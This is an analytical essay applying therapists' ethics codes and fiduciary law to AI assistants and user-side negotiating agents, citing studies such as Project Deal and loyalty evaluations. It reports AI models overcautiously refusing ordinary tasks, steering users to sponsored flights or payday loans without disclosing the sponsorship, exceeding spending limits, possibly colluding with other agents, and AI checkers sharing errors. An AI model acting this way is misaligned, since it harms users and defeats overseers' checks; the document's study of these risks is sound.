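The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002, last amended in 2016) contains general ideals and enforceable standards, several of which limit how psychologists may use their insight into clients.

Confidentiality rules address the danger that someone will use a client's disclosures against him, or that he will withhold information because he fears this. A psychologist may disclose confidential information without consent only if the law requires it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting someone from harm. She must also explain the limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of what she learns, at the start and again when circumstances change.

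A *multiple relationship* arises when a psychologist has a second role in a client's life, for example as his landlord or his sister's business partner. A therapist who also wants to sell her client a car has a reason to keep him trusting and agreeable. The code tells psychologists to avoid a second role if it could reasonably be expected to impair their work or if it risks exploiting or harming the client, but it permits harmless overlaps. Lestina and Walljasper write in *Proposed Standard for Multiple Relationships in the APA Ethical Principles of Psychologists* that the association revised this rule partly because rural psychologists often can't avoid overlapping roles.

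The code also forbids psychologists from exploiting clients or anyone else under their authority. Exploitation is a particular danger in therapy because of *transference*, in which a client redirects feelings from earlier relationships to the therapist. A man who spent his childhood trying to please his father may agree to almost anything to please his therapist, and she may recognise the pattern long before he does. Psychologists may not ask current therapy clients for testimonials. They also may not approach people in person to solicit business if those people's circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence.

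Such feelings, and the therapist's knowledge of them, can outlast the therapy. Psychologists may not have sex with clients, or with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. After that, the code permits it only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist, as the one who understood the other better, bears the burden of showing that she has not exploited the client.

A therapist who charges by the session has a reason to keep seeing a client who has recovered. The code therefore requires her to end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. To avoid abandoning him, she must normally prepare him for the ending and suggest other providers.

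A client can't know on the first day what he will end up revealing, so one signature is a poor basis for consent to everything that follows. Psychologists must explain the likely course of therapy, the fees and any involvement of third parties as early as feasible. The American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* treats informed consent as a continuing part of counselling. The association's draft revision would also require counsellors to tell clients when they use AI to keep records.

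### Checks on the professional

A therapist can misread a client, or her own motives, without noticing. Supervision brings in a second professional who is less likely to have the same blind spots. Under the psychologists' code, a trainee must tell her client that she is in training and who supervises her. A commentary from the American Psychiatric Association recommends consultation or supervision, clear boundaries and the separation of roles that may conflict.

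Licensing addresses the danger that a professional will ignore the rules. The psychologists' association can expel a member, and a licensing board can act against a psychologist whether or not she belongs to the association. Psychiatrists who break their association's principles risk a reprimand, suspension or expulsion, according to the Maryland Psychiatric Society's *Ethics Information*. The Health Professional Councils Authority's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) explains that the New South Wales regulator now judges psychologists by a code written by the national Psychology Board. None of this shows how often professionals break the rules, and associations and regulators can impose sanctions only when someone notices a violation.

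Professionals can also harm people they have never met. In 1964, a magazine asked psychiatrists whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit for office, and published answers from many who had never examined him. The American Psychiatric Association later adopted the Goldwater rule, which forbids its members to offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and have proper authorisation. Psychologists have a similar rule that is not limited to public figures. They may describe someone's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If that isn't practical, they must explain how the lack of one limits their conclusions.

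### Fiduciary duty and its four parts

Many of these rules reflect the broader legal idea of a *fiduciary duty*, a duty to act in the interest of a person who depends on one's judgement. Its central requirement is loyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that a lawyer who trades shares using information from a client breaches this duty even if the client loses nothing.

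In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies take on fiduciary duties when people use their AI assistants over long periods. These companies control how the assistant behaves, and users come to rely on it without being able to check whether it serves them. Lange also requires an *undertaking*, express or implied, to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on it. Control alone isn't enough, because employers have power over their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries.

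A company can give this undertaking through design, such as by building an assistant that expresses concern for users and encourages them to confide in it. Lange holds that terms of service can't cancel it. The washing-machine retailer's assistant probably wouldn't qualify, since the customer uses it briefly and knows that it sells for the retailer. A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months and trusted it with personal details.

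Lange applies four duties to developers:

- *Loyalty*: they must use their control over the assistant in the user's interest, without subordinating that interest to engagement or revenue.
- *Care*: they must exercise competent, informed judgement, which includes finding out about harms that users can't detect themselves.
- *Good faith*: they must change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship and with what users can reasonably expect from it.
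- *Candour*: they must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and when something important changes.

A professional can breach the duty of loyalty without harming the client. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she partly owns has done wrong even if the business thrives, because her own interest affected the decision. This matters for AI assistants because users would struggle to prove that a particular reply harmed them.

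Lange argues that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour, and by having outsiders review training. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. He thinks AI conflicts are harder to neutralise than a financial adviser's. The adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas a company may optimise the assistant itself for engagement. This problem applies only to companies that do optimise for engagement. Lange sees no conflict in using feedback that tracks whether the assistant helped people.

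The duty of care could require more surveillance. A user reading one reply at a time may not notice that he has grown dependent on an assistant over six months, but the company could see the pattern across many users. Lange argues that a company that could find such a pattern and doesn't look has already breached its duty, though he acknowledges that looking means watching users more closely. He would let a company limit monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. An outsider would have trouble telling these motives apart without records of why the company made its choice.

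The duty of candour covers what an assistant implies as well as what its terms state. A companion that promises always to be there misleads its user if the company has made no such commitment. Lange cites research on Replika in which the share of mental-health posts in a user community rose about fivefold after an undisclosed update. Upset users may have been more likely to post, so the increase doesn't show how many users the update distressed.

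Good faith is the most debatable of the four duties. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects to lose engagement. The company announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users didn't authorise the company to impose its view of what is good for them. But he also argues that flattery breaches candour, so a company with a flattering assistant may have to make it push back more. Candour could therefore require an update that good faith forbids, depending on the company's reason for making it. Lange suggests giving users a setting where possible, which would resolve some cases, but a setting that lets users bring back the flattery would still breach candour.

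### Loyalty to users and loyalty to shareholders

In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold personal data as *information fiduciaries*. Like doctors and lawyers, these companies learn a great deal about people who know little about them, so he argued that they should not use that information against those people. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) extends the proposal to generative AI, hoping to move companies away from business models that exploit users' information.

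Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention, the interests of its users and shareholders will conflict constantly. Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce the duty at that scale, and feared that calling companies fiduciaries would prevent stronger measures.

Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that the two loyalties already coexist in healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients sometimes override duties to shareholders. Directors must also pursue profit within the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand that directors violate it. Lange limits his proposal to extended use of AI assistants and offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

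These replies deal with the legal conflict better than the commercial one. A private hospital may be tempted to overtreat, but it can make money by curing people, whereas a company that sells advertisers access to people at their most receptive moments earns its money from something loyalty would forbid. By Lange's reasoning, the company would have to stop selling that access if it could not neutralise the conflict. The duty would then amount to a ban on that business model, and a legislature that wanted such a ban could pass it directly, with less room for argument about what loyalty means. Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker against a company funded by subscriptions, though it too gains when users find it hard to leave.

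Writers also disagree about what triggers the duty. Balkin bases it mainly on the handling of personal data, while Erickson bases it on human-like design that leads people to treat a system as an adviser. Erickson's view explains why a companion app should owe its users more than a search engine does, but a company could try to escape the duty by making its assistant sound colder while still drawing the same conclusions about its users.

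### Who would owe the duty

An AI agent has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages, so a duty placed on the software would be unenforceable. *Designing Loyalty*, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published in August 2026, would place the duty on both the developer that trains the model and the company that deploys it. Lange divides the duty according to what each company controls. A company that trains a model would answer for what it optimises the model to do, and a company that sets the rules for intervening in conversations would answer for those rules. The two companies could still blame each other, for example when a retailer adds sales instructions to a model that was already good at persuasion.

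Genasci Smith and colleagues think existing American common law is unlikely to impose the duty, because it requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions. They want Congress to create it by statute, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. It would apply only when an AI agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within that task. They propose four obligations:

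- disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

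The brief lists disclosure first but doesn't consider it enough. If a travel-booking program books an expensive hotel owned by a partner company, a notice about the partnership won't show the user the cheaper, better-reviewed hotel that the program passed over. The brief's main real-world example is Amazon's shopping agent, which uses a customer's purchase history to recommend products. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs their interests against its profit margins or advertisers. This establishes that Amazon has an incentive to steer people, but not that it does so.

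Lawsuits would do little to deter steering, because users rarely see it and each loses only a small amount. Suppose a company earns a $20 commission whenever its agent books a hotel that costs the user $30 too much. If one user in 200 finds out and recovers the $30, the company pays an average of 15 cents per booking. To remove the profit, the penalty for each detected booking would have to reach

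$20 × 200 = $4,000

Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. That would help with obvious failures, such as an agent deleting someone's emails, but less with steering, because the company would have to report conduct that it profits from and that nobody else has noticed. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would require providers to register with the FTC and would forbid agents to benefit the provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared.

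### Which rules transfer

A therapist is one accountable person with perhaps a few dozen clients, while an AI assistant may serve millions of people and belong to a company that sells other products. These differences affect some professional rules much more than others.

The duty of confidentiality transfers well to AI systems. A company can control which employees and programs have access to a conversation, and it can delete the record, whereas a therapist can't delete a memory. The stakes are higher, though, because one security failure could expose millions of people. A therapist can use what she learned from 49 anxious clients to treat the fiftieth without revealing anything about them, but a model trained on private conversations may reproduce parts of those conversations.

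The rule on multiple relationships can't apply in full to general-purpose AI assistants, because people value being able to use the same assistant for both a tax return and a divorce. Like the rural psychologist, these assistants need a rule that targets harmful overlaps, above all the one between confidant and seller. Those two roles are easier to separate in software, because a company can build a sales program that never receives what the user confided, while a therapist who also sells cars can't forget what she heard in a session.

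Exploitation is harder to identify when nobody intends it. A therapist who flatters a lonely client into paying for more sessions can ask herself what she is doing, but an AI assistant may have learned to do the same in training. The ban on exploitation is still useful if it applies to the company that makes the assistant and covers the assistant's effects on users, because the company then has to look for those effects.

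An AI company could borrow from professional consent rules and ask users for consent again when the subject becomes more sensitive or when it wants to use their information for something new. A user who agreed to personalisation while planning meals has not obviously agreed to it for conversations about his marriage.

The two-year rule on sex with former clients guards against influence that outlasts the relationship, and a stored user model poses the same danger. A company could delete the model when someone closes his account, or at least stop using it for sales. It should also let old conclusions expire while he is still a user. The psychologists' code forbids decisions based on test results that are out of date for the purpose, and a note that someone is "newly divorced" can be out of date within a year.

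The duty to end treatment suits coaching and companion apps better than general assistants, since help with a task like a spreadsheet isn't treatment. An app that claims to reduce loneliness could check whether its users are less lonely after six months, and suggest other help if they aren't. A company paid by subscription has a financial reason not to check, and therapists need the rule because they have the same kind of incentive to keep treating clients.

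Supervisors would have to rely on samples and statistics, since they could not discuss millions of users one by one. The company can find patterns that no single therapist would see, but letting reviewers read conversations conflicts with confidentiality. The psychologists' code offers a partial answer. Psychologists who consult colleagues must share only what the consultation requires and avoid identifying the client where they can.

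The rule against judging people without an adequate examination is easy for an AI assistant to follow when a user asks about someone else. If a user asks whether her ex-husband is a narcissist, the assistant can decline to diagnose him from her account alone. The rule is harder to follow when the assistant draws conclusions about its own users. In the interview studies described earlier, language models' personality scores were only weakly related to people's questionnaire answers, so a chat would often not be an adequate examination.

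Licensing is the professional safeguard that is hardest to apply to AI assistants. An assistant has no licence to revoke, so a regulator would have to license the company instead. Suspending a therapist disrupts a few dozen people, but suspending a popular assistant could cut off millions, including some who depend on it. The regulator would therefore hesitate to do it, and the company would know that. Smaller sanctions would be more credible, such as barring the company from selling to users of its companion app while leaving the app running.

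### Laws on AI therapy

Some American states have begun to regulate AI systems that do the work of therapists. A 2025 Illinois law forbids offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. The same year, Nevada barred companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental healthcare.

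Utah's 2025 law permits mental-health chatbots but bars their suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions, and from using users' messages to choose which outside products to advertise to them. This comes closest to the professional approach because it lets the chatbot understand the user but limits the commercial use of that understanding.

These laws cover systems that offer therapy or appear to. Someone who talks to a general-purpose assistant every night about his panic attacks may have much the same conversation without the same protection. Broader state rules are also unsettled. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Colorado replaced its general AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

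### A grieving user and a travel company

Suppose Martin has used an AI assistant for two years, mostly for work. Then he asks it to help him write a eulogy, cancel his mother's phone contract and find out why he keeps waking at four. The assistant infers that his mother has died and that he is grieving. The company that owns the assistant also sells holidays. A week after the funeral, the assistant suggests he could do with a break and offers him five nights at one of the company's seaside hotels for $1,900.

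A therapist who did this would break several rules. She would be acting as both confidant and travel agent, using what her client told her in confidence for a purpose he had not agreed to, and seeking business from him when his circumstances left him open to undue influence. The rule on soliciting business covers only in-person approaches, but an offer made inside a private conversation creates the same danger.

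Under Lange's account, the company would probably be Martin's fiduciary, because he has used the assistant for two years and it has stored his personal details. The company would breach its duty of loyalty if it let its interest in selling the holiday displace its judgement of what was good for him, even if he enjoyed the trip. Its duty of candour would require it to tell him that it owns the hotel, and its duty of care would require it to find out whether bereaved customers tend to regret or cancel such trips. If the company had added holiday sales to the assistant long after he started using it, he could also complain that this was not the relationship he had entered.

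The proposal from Genasci Smith and colleagues would protect Martin less at this point, because it applies when an agent acts with delegated authority and he hasn't asked for a holiday. If the data rule covered the eulogy as a delegated task, the company would need his informed consent to use what it learned from the eulogy to sell him a trip. But if he had only talked about his mother, there might be no delegated task. Utah's advertising rule might not help either, because an assistant he uses mostly for work is probably not a mental-health chatbot.

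A ban on inferring grief would go too far. To write the eulogy, the assistant has to take into account that the user's mother has died. It can also use that information to stop suggesting Mother's Day gifts or to mention a local bereavement group. These uses serve the purpose he came for. The company could keep the inference within the conversation and not share it with its travel business.

Now suppose that in June Martin asks for a holiday himself. The assistant may reasonably remember that he wanted somewhere quiet, and the company's own hotel may be the best choice. The assistant should tell him who owns the hotel, show him comparable ones and charge him what it would charge anyone else. If he says he would rather wait, it should not try to sell him the holiday again on the anniversary of the funeral.

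## AI agents that deal with other AI systems on a user's behalf

The washing-machine customer could send her own AI agent to haggle with the shop's assistant. Rajan was thinking of this possibility when he asked whether Brunnermeier's contest was really humans against AI, or humans with AI on both sides. If her agent could understand the shop's assistant for her, it would matter less that she can't. But she would then need to know whether her agent is as good as the shop's, and whether it acts in her interest.

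### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies agents by who controls them. A *platform agent* belongs to a platform company, such as Amazon or Google, and serves that company's interests. An *agent advocate* is under the user's control and serves only her interests. Real agents may fall between the two.

A platform agent is harder to guard against than the shop's assistant, because it appears to act for the user, while the shop's assistant openly belongs to the other side. Kapoor and colleagues compare a lawyer, who represents one party, with a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two. A platform agent would go between two sides like the matchmaker, but it would also pursue its owner's interests and decide what the two sides can do. It might search for washing machines for a customer, show her only sellers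 that pay its owner a commission, and learn from each search how much she will spend.

Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful agents to be platform agents unless someone intervenes, since platform companies already have the users, the data and the money. They list several things that advocates would need:

- capable open models, which anyone can download and run, and affordable computing power;
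- competition rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and a right for users to take their data elsewhere;
- credentials that state what an agent can do and who answers for it;
- shared protocols that let agents from different makers deal with one another;
- clearinghouses, independent services that check transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation and give users a way to seek redress.

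Kapoor and colleagues also consider three sets of objections. One is that platform agents may never become a serious problem, because agents may stay unreliable, sellers may block them, or people may prefer the convenience of platform agents. They reply that even if only some of the risks occurred, these would justify moving towards advocates.

Another objection is that AI advocates may not be feasible. Nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, a company that builds advocates may later decide to serve itself, and earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' power often failed. Proponents answer with the measures listed above, and argue that agents can work across many services at once, so users can more easily leave any one of them. This answer addresses access and competition better than loyalty, because an open model in a fair market can still give bad advice.

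The last objection is that advocates would do nothing about criminals who use agents, or about agents that collude or fail together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates address only the harms of platform agents, but call advocates a "pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves list the worry that advocates could embolden malicious users.

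### What an advocate could do

Suppose the customer tells her advocate about the flood and gives it a limit of $600. It could help her in four ways, some of which researchers have tested much more than others.

- *Negotiate.* It could open at $540 and keep going long after she would have got bored. Researchers have tested this most.
- *Withhold data that reveals her.* It could leave out the flood. Simulated negotiations have tested a simple version of this, with poor results.
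- *Flag manipulation.* It could warn her that a "last discount" may be an invention. The closest test used a short request that makes steering harder, not a warning.
- *Predict the other side's tactics.* It could work out whether the assistant gives way on the third request. The negotiation studies below measured prices and deals, not predictions.

Agents can close deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts while each side had private information. They reached agreement in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, but took about three rounds where perfectly rational bargainers would have needed one or one and a half. The deals captured about 95 per cent of the possible value before a penalty for delay, and about two-thirds after it. Delay would matter less when buying a washing machine, because two programs can exchange three offers in seconds.

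### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic tested a market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging service without consulting anyone.

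Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which version was real only after the survey. It was one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

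The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku.

| Outcome | With Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 points higher | No |

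The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model gained sellers about 13 per cent of that price and saved buyers about 12 per cent. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that these estimates may be somewhat high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. Haggling instructions seemed to matter much less. Telling an agent to haggle aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of people who did so.

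Anthropic concluded that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results.

The fairness ratings support this conclusion better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference. The rankings also covered everything a person had bought and sold, and someone might accept losing a few dollars on a bike to get the right snowboard. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, while a real customer would see only one and have even less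 chance of noticing that her agent was weak.

Project Deal tested general capability, not how well agents model one another. Opus may have done better partly by asking for more, which requires no model of the buyer. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers made offers, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. The participants were also Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, in a market the company had not made especially competitive. A retailer's agent would probably bargain harder.

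### When one agent is weaker

An independent study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern with different models. Nine language models negotiated over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the cost of a weak agent, the study compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which an older or smaller model took one side. Weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average, and weak buyers paid roughly 2 per cent more.

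These percentages come from just 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million. Property must therefore dominate them, so the percentages may not apply to a washing machine, and the models are also old. More generally, changing the seller's agent affected the discount more than changing the buyer's. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds for newer models, a shop would gain more from a better agent than a customer would.

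Many of the buyers' agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then raised their asking price to that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted. DeepSeek's models and the newer OpenAI models never overpaid in this way. But agents with bigger budgets generally bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest.

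An advocate that did not mention the flood would therefore still have to avoid revealing her limit and watch for less obvious clues, like the "hook turn" that pointed GPT-4 to Melbourne. Good bargaining may also achieve little if she has nowhere else to shop. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers' agents consistently did worse against a seller with a monopoly.

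### The regress

To represent a customer well, an AI agent needs information that she would hide from the shop, such as her spending limit, her bank balance and how badly she needs the product. But she can't understand the agent any better than she can understand the shop's AI assistant. If she uses a second agent to monitor the first, she has to trust the second, and perhaps a third to monitor that one.

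A shopper can end up worse off by telling her own AI agent the most she is willing to pay. The shop's assistant has to infer that limit from a few messages, but her agent has it directly from her. If the company that owns the agent takes a commission from the shop, it has a reason to use her limit against her. The agent could then harm her more than an assistant she knows is working for the shop.

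The regress is not hopeless, because each new agent can require less trust than the one before. A second agent that only compares receipts with her instructions needs to know very little about her and doesn't need to negotiate. The chain can also end with something that requires no trust in an AI system, such as a bank that refuses any payment above $600. Replies to the regress are best judged by whether they reduce the trust she needs at each step or merely pass it on to someone else.

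### What sponsorship does to advice

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how commercial interests affect an agent's recommendations. The study gave 23 language models the role of a booking assistant on a travel website. The website's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid it a commission. Each model then had to recommend one of two similar flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

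Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. All of these models now have successors.

The models' advice also depended on how wealthy the user seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time when details in the request suggested that the user was well off, and 49 per cent of the time when the details suggested that she was not. An agent's model of the user can therefore affect who gets the more expensive recommendation, even when nobody has told the agent to treat rich and poor customers differently.

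In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who checked every fact could still have missed the conflict of interest.

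These were platform agents following a suggestion from their operator, so the results don't show that an advocate would behave the same way. They do show that telling a model to be loyal may not be enough. When the researchers told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended them more than 90 per cent of the time.

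Users can defend themselves well against sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open models and from 53 per cent to zero in the OpenAI models. A user's AI agent could add the request to every search automatically, without needing to detect any manipulation.

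A price comparison table helps only if it can include a better option. Maier and colleagues also had users describe money troubles to an assistant that had been instructed to promote payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans. The open models promoted these loans in 96 per cent of replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers don't expect price comparisons to fix this, because the user may need advice not to borrow at all.

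### Testing an agent's loyalty

One reply to the regress is that someone else could verify the advocate's loyalty. The Loyal Agents initiative, a collaboration between Stanford and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, is working on this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral rating service for agents, a way for users to authorise an agent and withdraw that permission, and a protocol that connects chatbots to separate stores of the user's information. According to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended its second workshop.

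*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a loyalty test for AI agents that the initiative commissioned. Whether AI agents have a fiduciary duty is unsettled, so the test starts from a contract instead. A company promises specific behaviour, such as disclosing commissions, and a separate file lists what the user has authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops. Testers can check whether the agent keeps to both. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted duties of this kind.

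The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Seven programs check for particular behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, and a language model judges each reply as a whole. No agent from the initiative was ready, so Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, with the contract's duties in its instructions. In April 2026, the AI judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer replies and all 7 business replies.

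All seven failures came from excessive caution, which would make an agent a safe but fairly useless advocate. For example, the model refused to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant because it applied its purchasing limits to everything it did.

The results are much weaker evidence of loyalty than the pass rates suggest. Only 3 of the 47 scenarios tested how the agent handled a conflict of interest. It passed all three, but an agent that fails such tests 63 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing three in a row. In one of the three, the agent was supposed to disclose any commissions when it recommended televisions, and it passed the conflict check without explicitly mentioning them.

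Greenwood also corrected the December 2025 version, in which the conflict check had misleadingly passed replies in scenarios that contained no sign of a conflict. He acknowledges that the test does not cover long relationships, deliberate attacks on the agent, the incentives created by its training, or effects on the whole market. Long relationships are the most important omission because an advocate learns more about its user every month.

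Verification therefore shifts some of the user's trust to the tester, just as licensing surgeons shifts some of a patient's trust to the licensing board. Verification is still worthwhile if the tester has no stake in the user's purchases and publishes its methods, as Greenwood has done. A rating service would also need many more scenarios in which loyalty to the user costs the agent's owner money.

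### Narrow scope, local operation and competition

Limiting what an advocate can do reduces the need for trust more directly. The customer can hire one for a single purchase and tell it nothing about her health or marriage. She can also give it a limit of $580, even if she would pay $600. If it reveals that limit, the seller still won't learn that she would pay $20 more. The lower limit may also make the advocate bargain harder, though she could lose a deal at $590 that she would have accepted.

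A user's bank or payment service should enforce her spending limit, because the agent may not keep to it. In simulated negotiations by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents exceeded their budgets in anywhere from 0.4 per cent of cases, with GPT-4o mini, to almost 12 per cent, with a small Qwen model. Restricting what the agent knows about the user can also make it less useful. For example, it can't rule out machines that won't fit through her doorway if it doesn't know the doorway is narrow.

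Running the advocate on her own computer would keep her information from the company that made the agent, but it would not make the agent's decisions easier to understand. A model small enough for a laptop may also bargain worse than the one in the shop's data centre, a mismatch that Zhu and colleagues warn about. If their figure of 2 per cent applied when she bought a $600 machine, the smaller model would cost her $12, which many people might willingly pay for the privacy. Kapoor and colleagues doubted in 2025 that effective advocates would run on personal devices soon, and suggested an encrypted private cloud as an alternative.

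Competition between advocates should reward the loyal ones, but only if people can tell which ones are loyal. Project Deal suggests that they often can't. Someone whose agent regularly overpays by $12 may give it five stars because it is quick and polite. An organisation that sent many agents to buy the same goods could compare the prices they paid and publish the results. Users would also need to be able to switch, and an advocate that has spent years learning their habits is hard to replace unless they can take that information with them.

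### Agents that check one another

Several agents might also watch each other. The customer's advocate could negotiate while an agent from another company checks its recommendations for bias. Suppose each misses a disloyal recommendation 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 4 per cent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

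With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 12 per cent of disloyal recommendations, three times as many.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Using the two best models on the market to check each other could therefore be a less independent check than it seems. In Greenwood's loyalty test, both the agent and the model that judged it came from OpenAI.

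Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters when AI models act as judges. Among ten of them, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, the difference seemed statistically significant only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

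Choosing checkers from different companies may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even at high effort. The reason wasn't clear from the study, though some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard. The judges were grading ordinary work, so researchers would have to measure separately how often AI checkers miss the same disloyal advice.

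Agents that deal with each other could also learn to cooperate against their users' interests. Rajan cites research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI trading agents learned to coordinate without being instructed to. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, GPT-4o closed more deals with other GPT models than with models from other families in four of five markets. This may just mean that similar models bargain in compatible ways. But a user who sees only the finished deal can't tell whether it came from compatible bargaining or from her agent conceding to the seller's.

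Second opinions are still useful when judges share errors, since even 3.5 independent judges are better than one. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to learn which mistakes they share before relying on their agreement. For an advocate, these cases could be purchases in which the testers have planted a hidden commission. Some checks can be done without language models. A simple program that looks up the same washing machine at 20 other shops would be unlikely to make the advocate's mistakes, and the customer could check its results herself.
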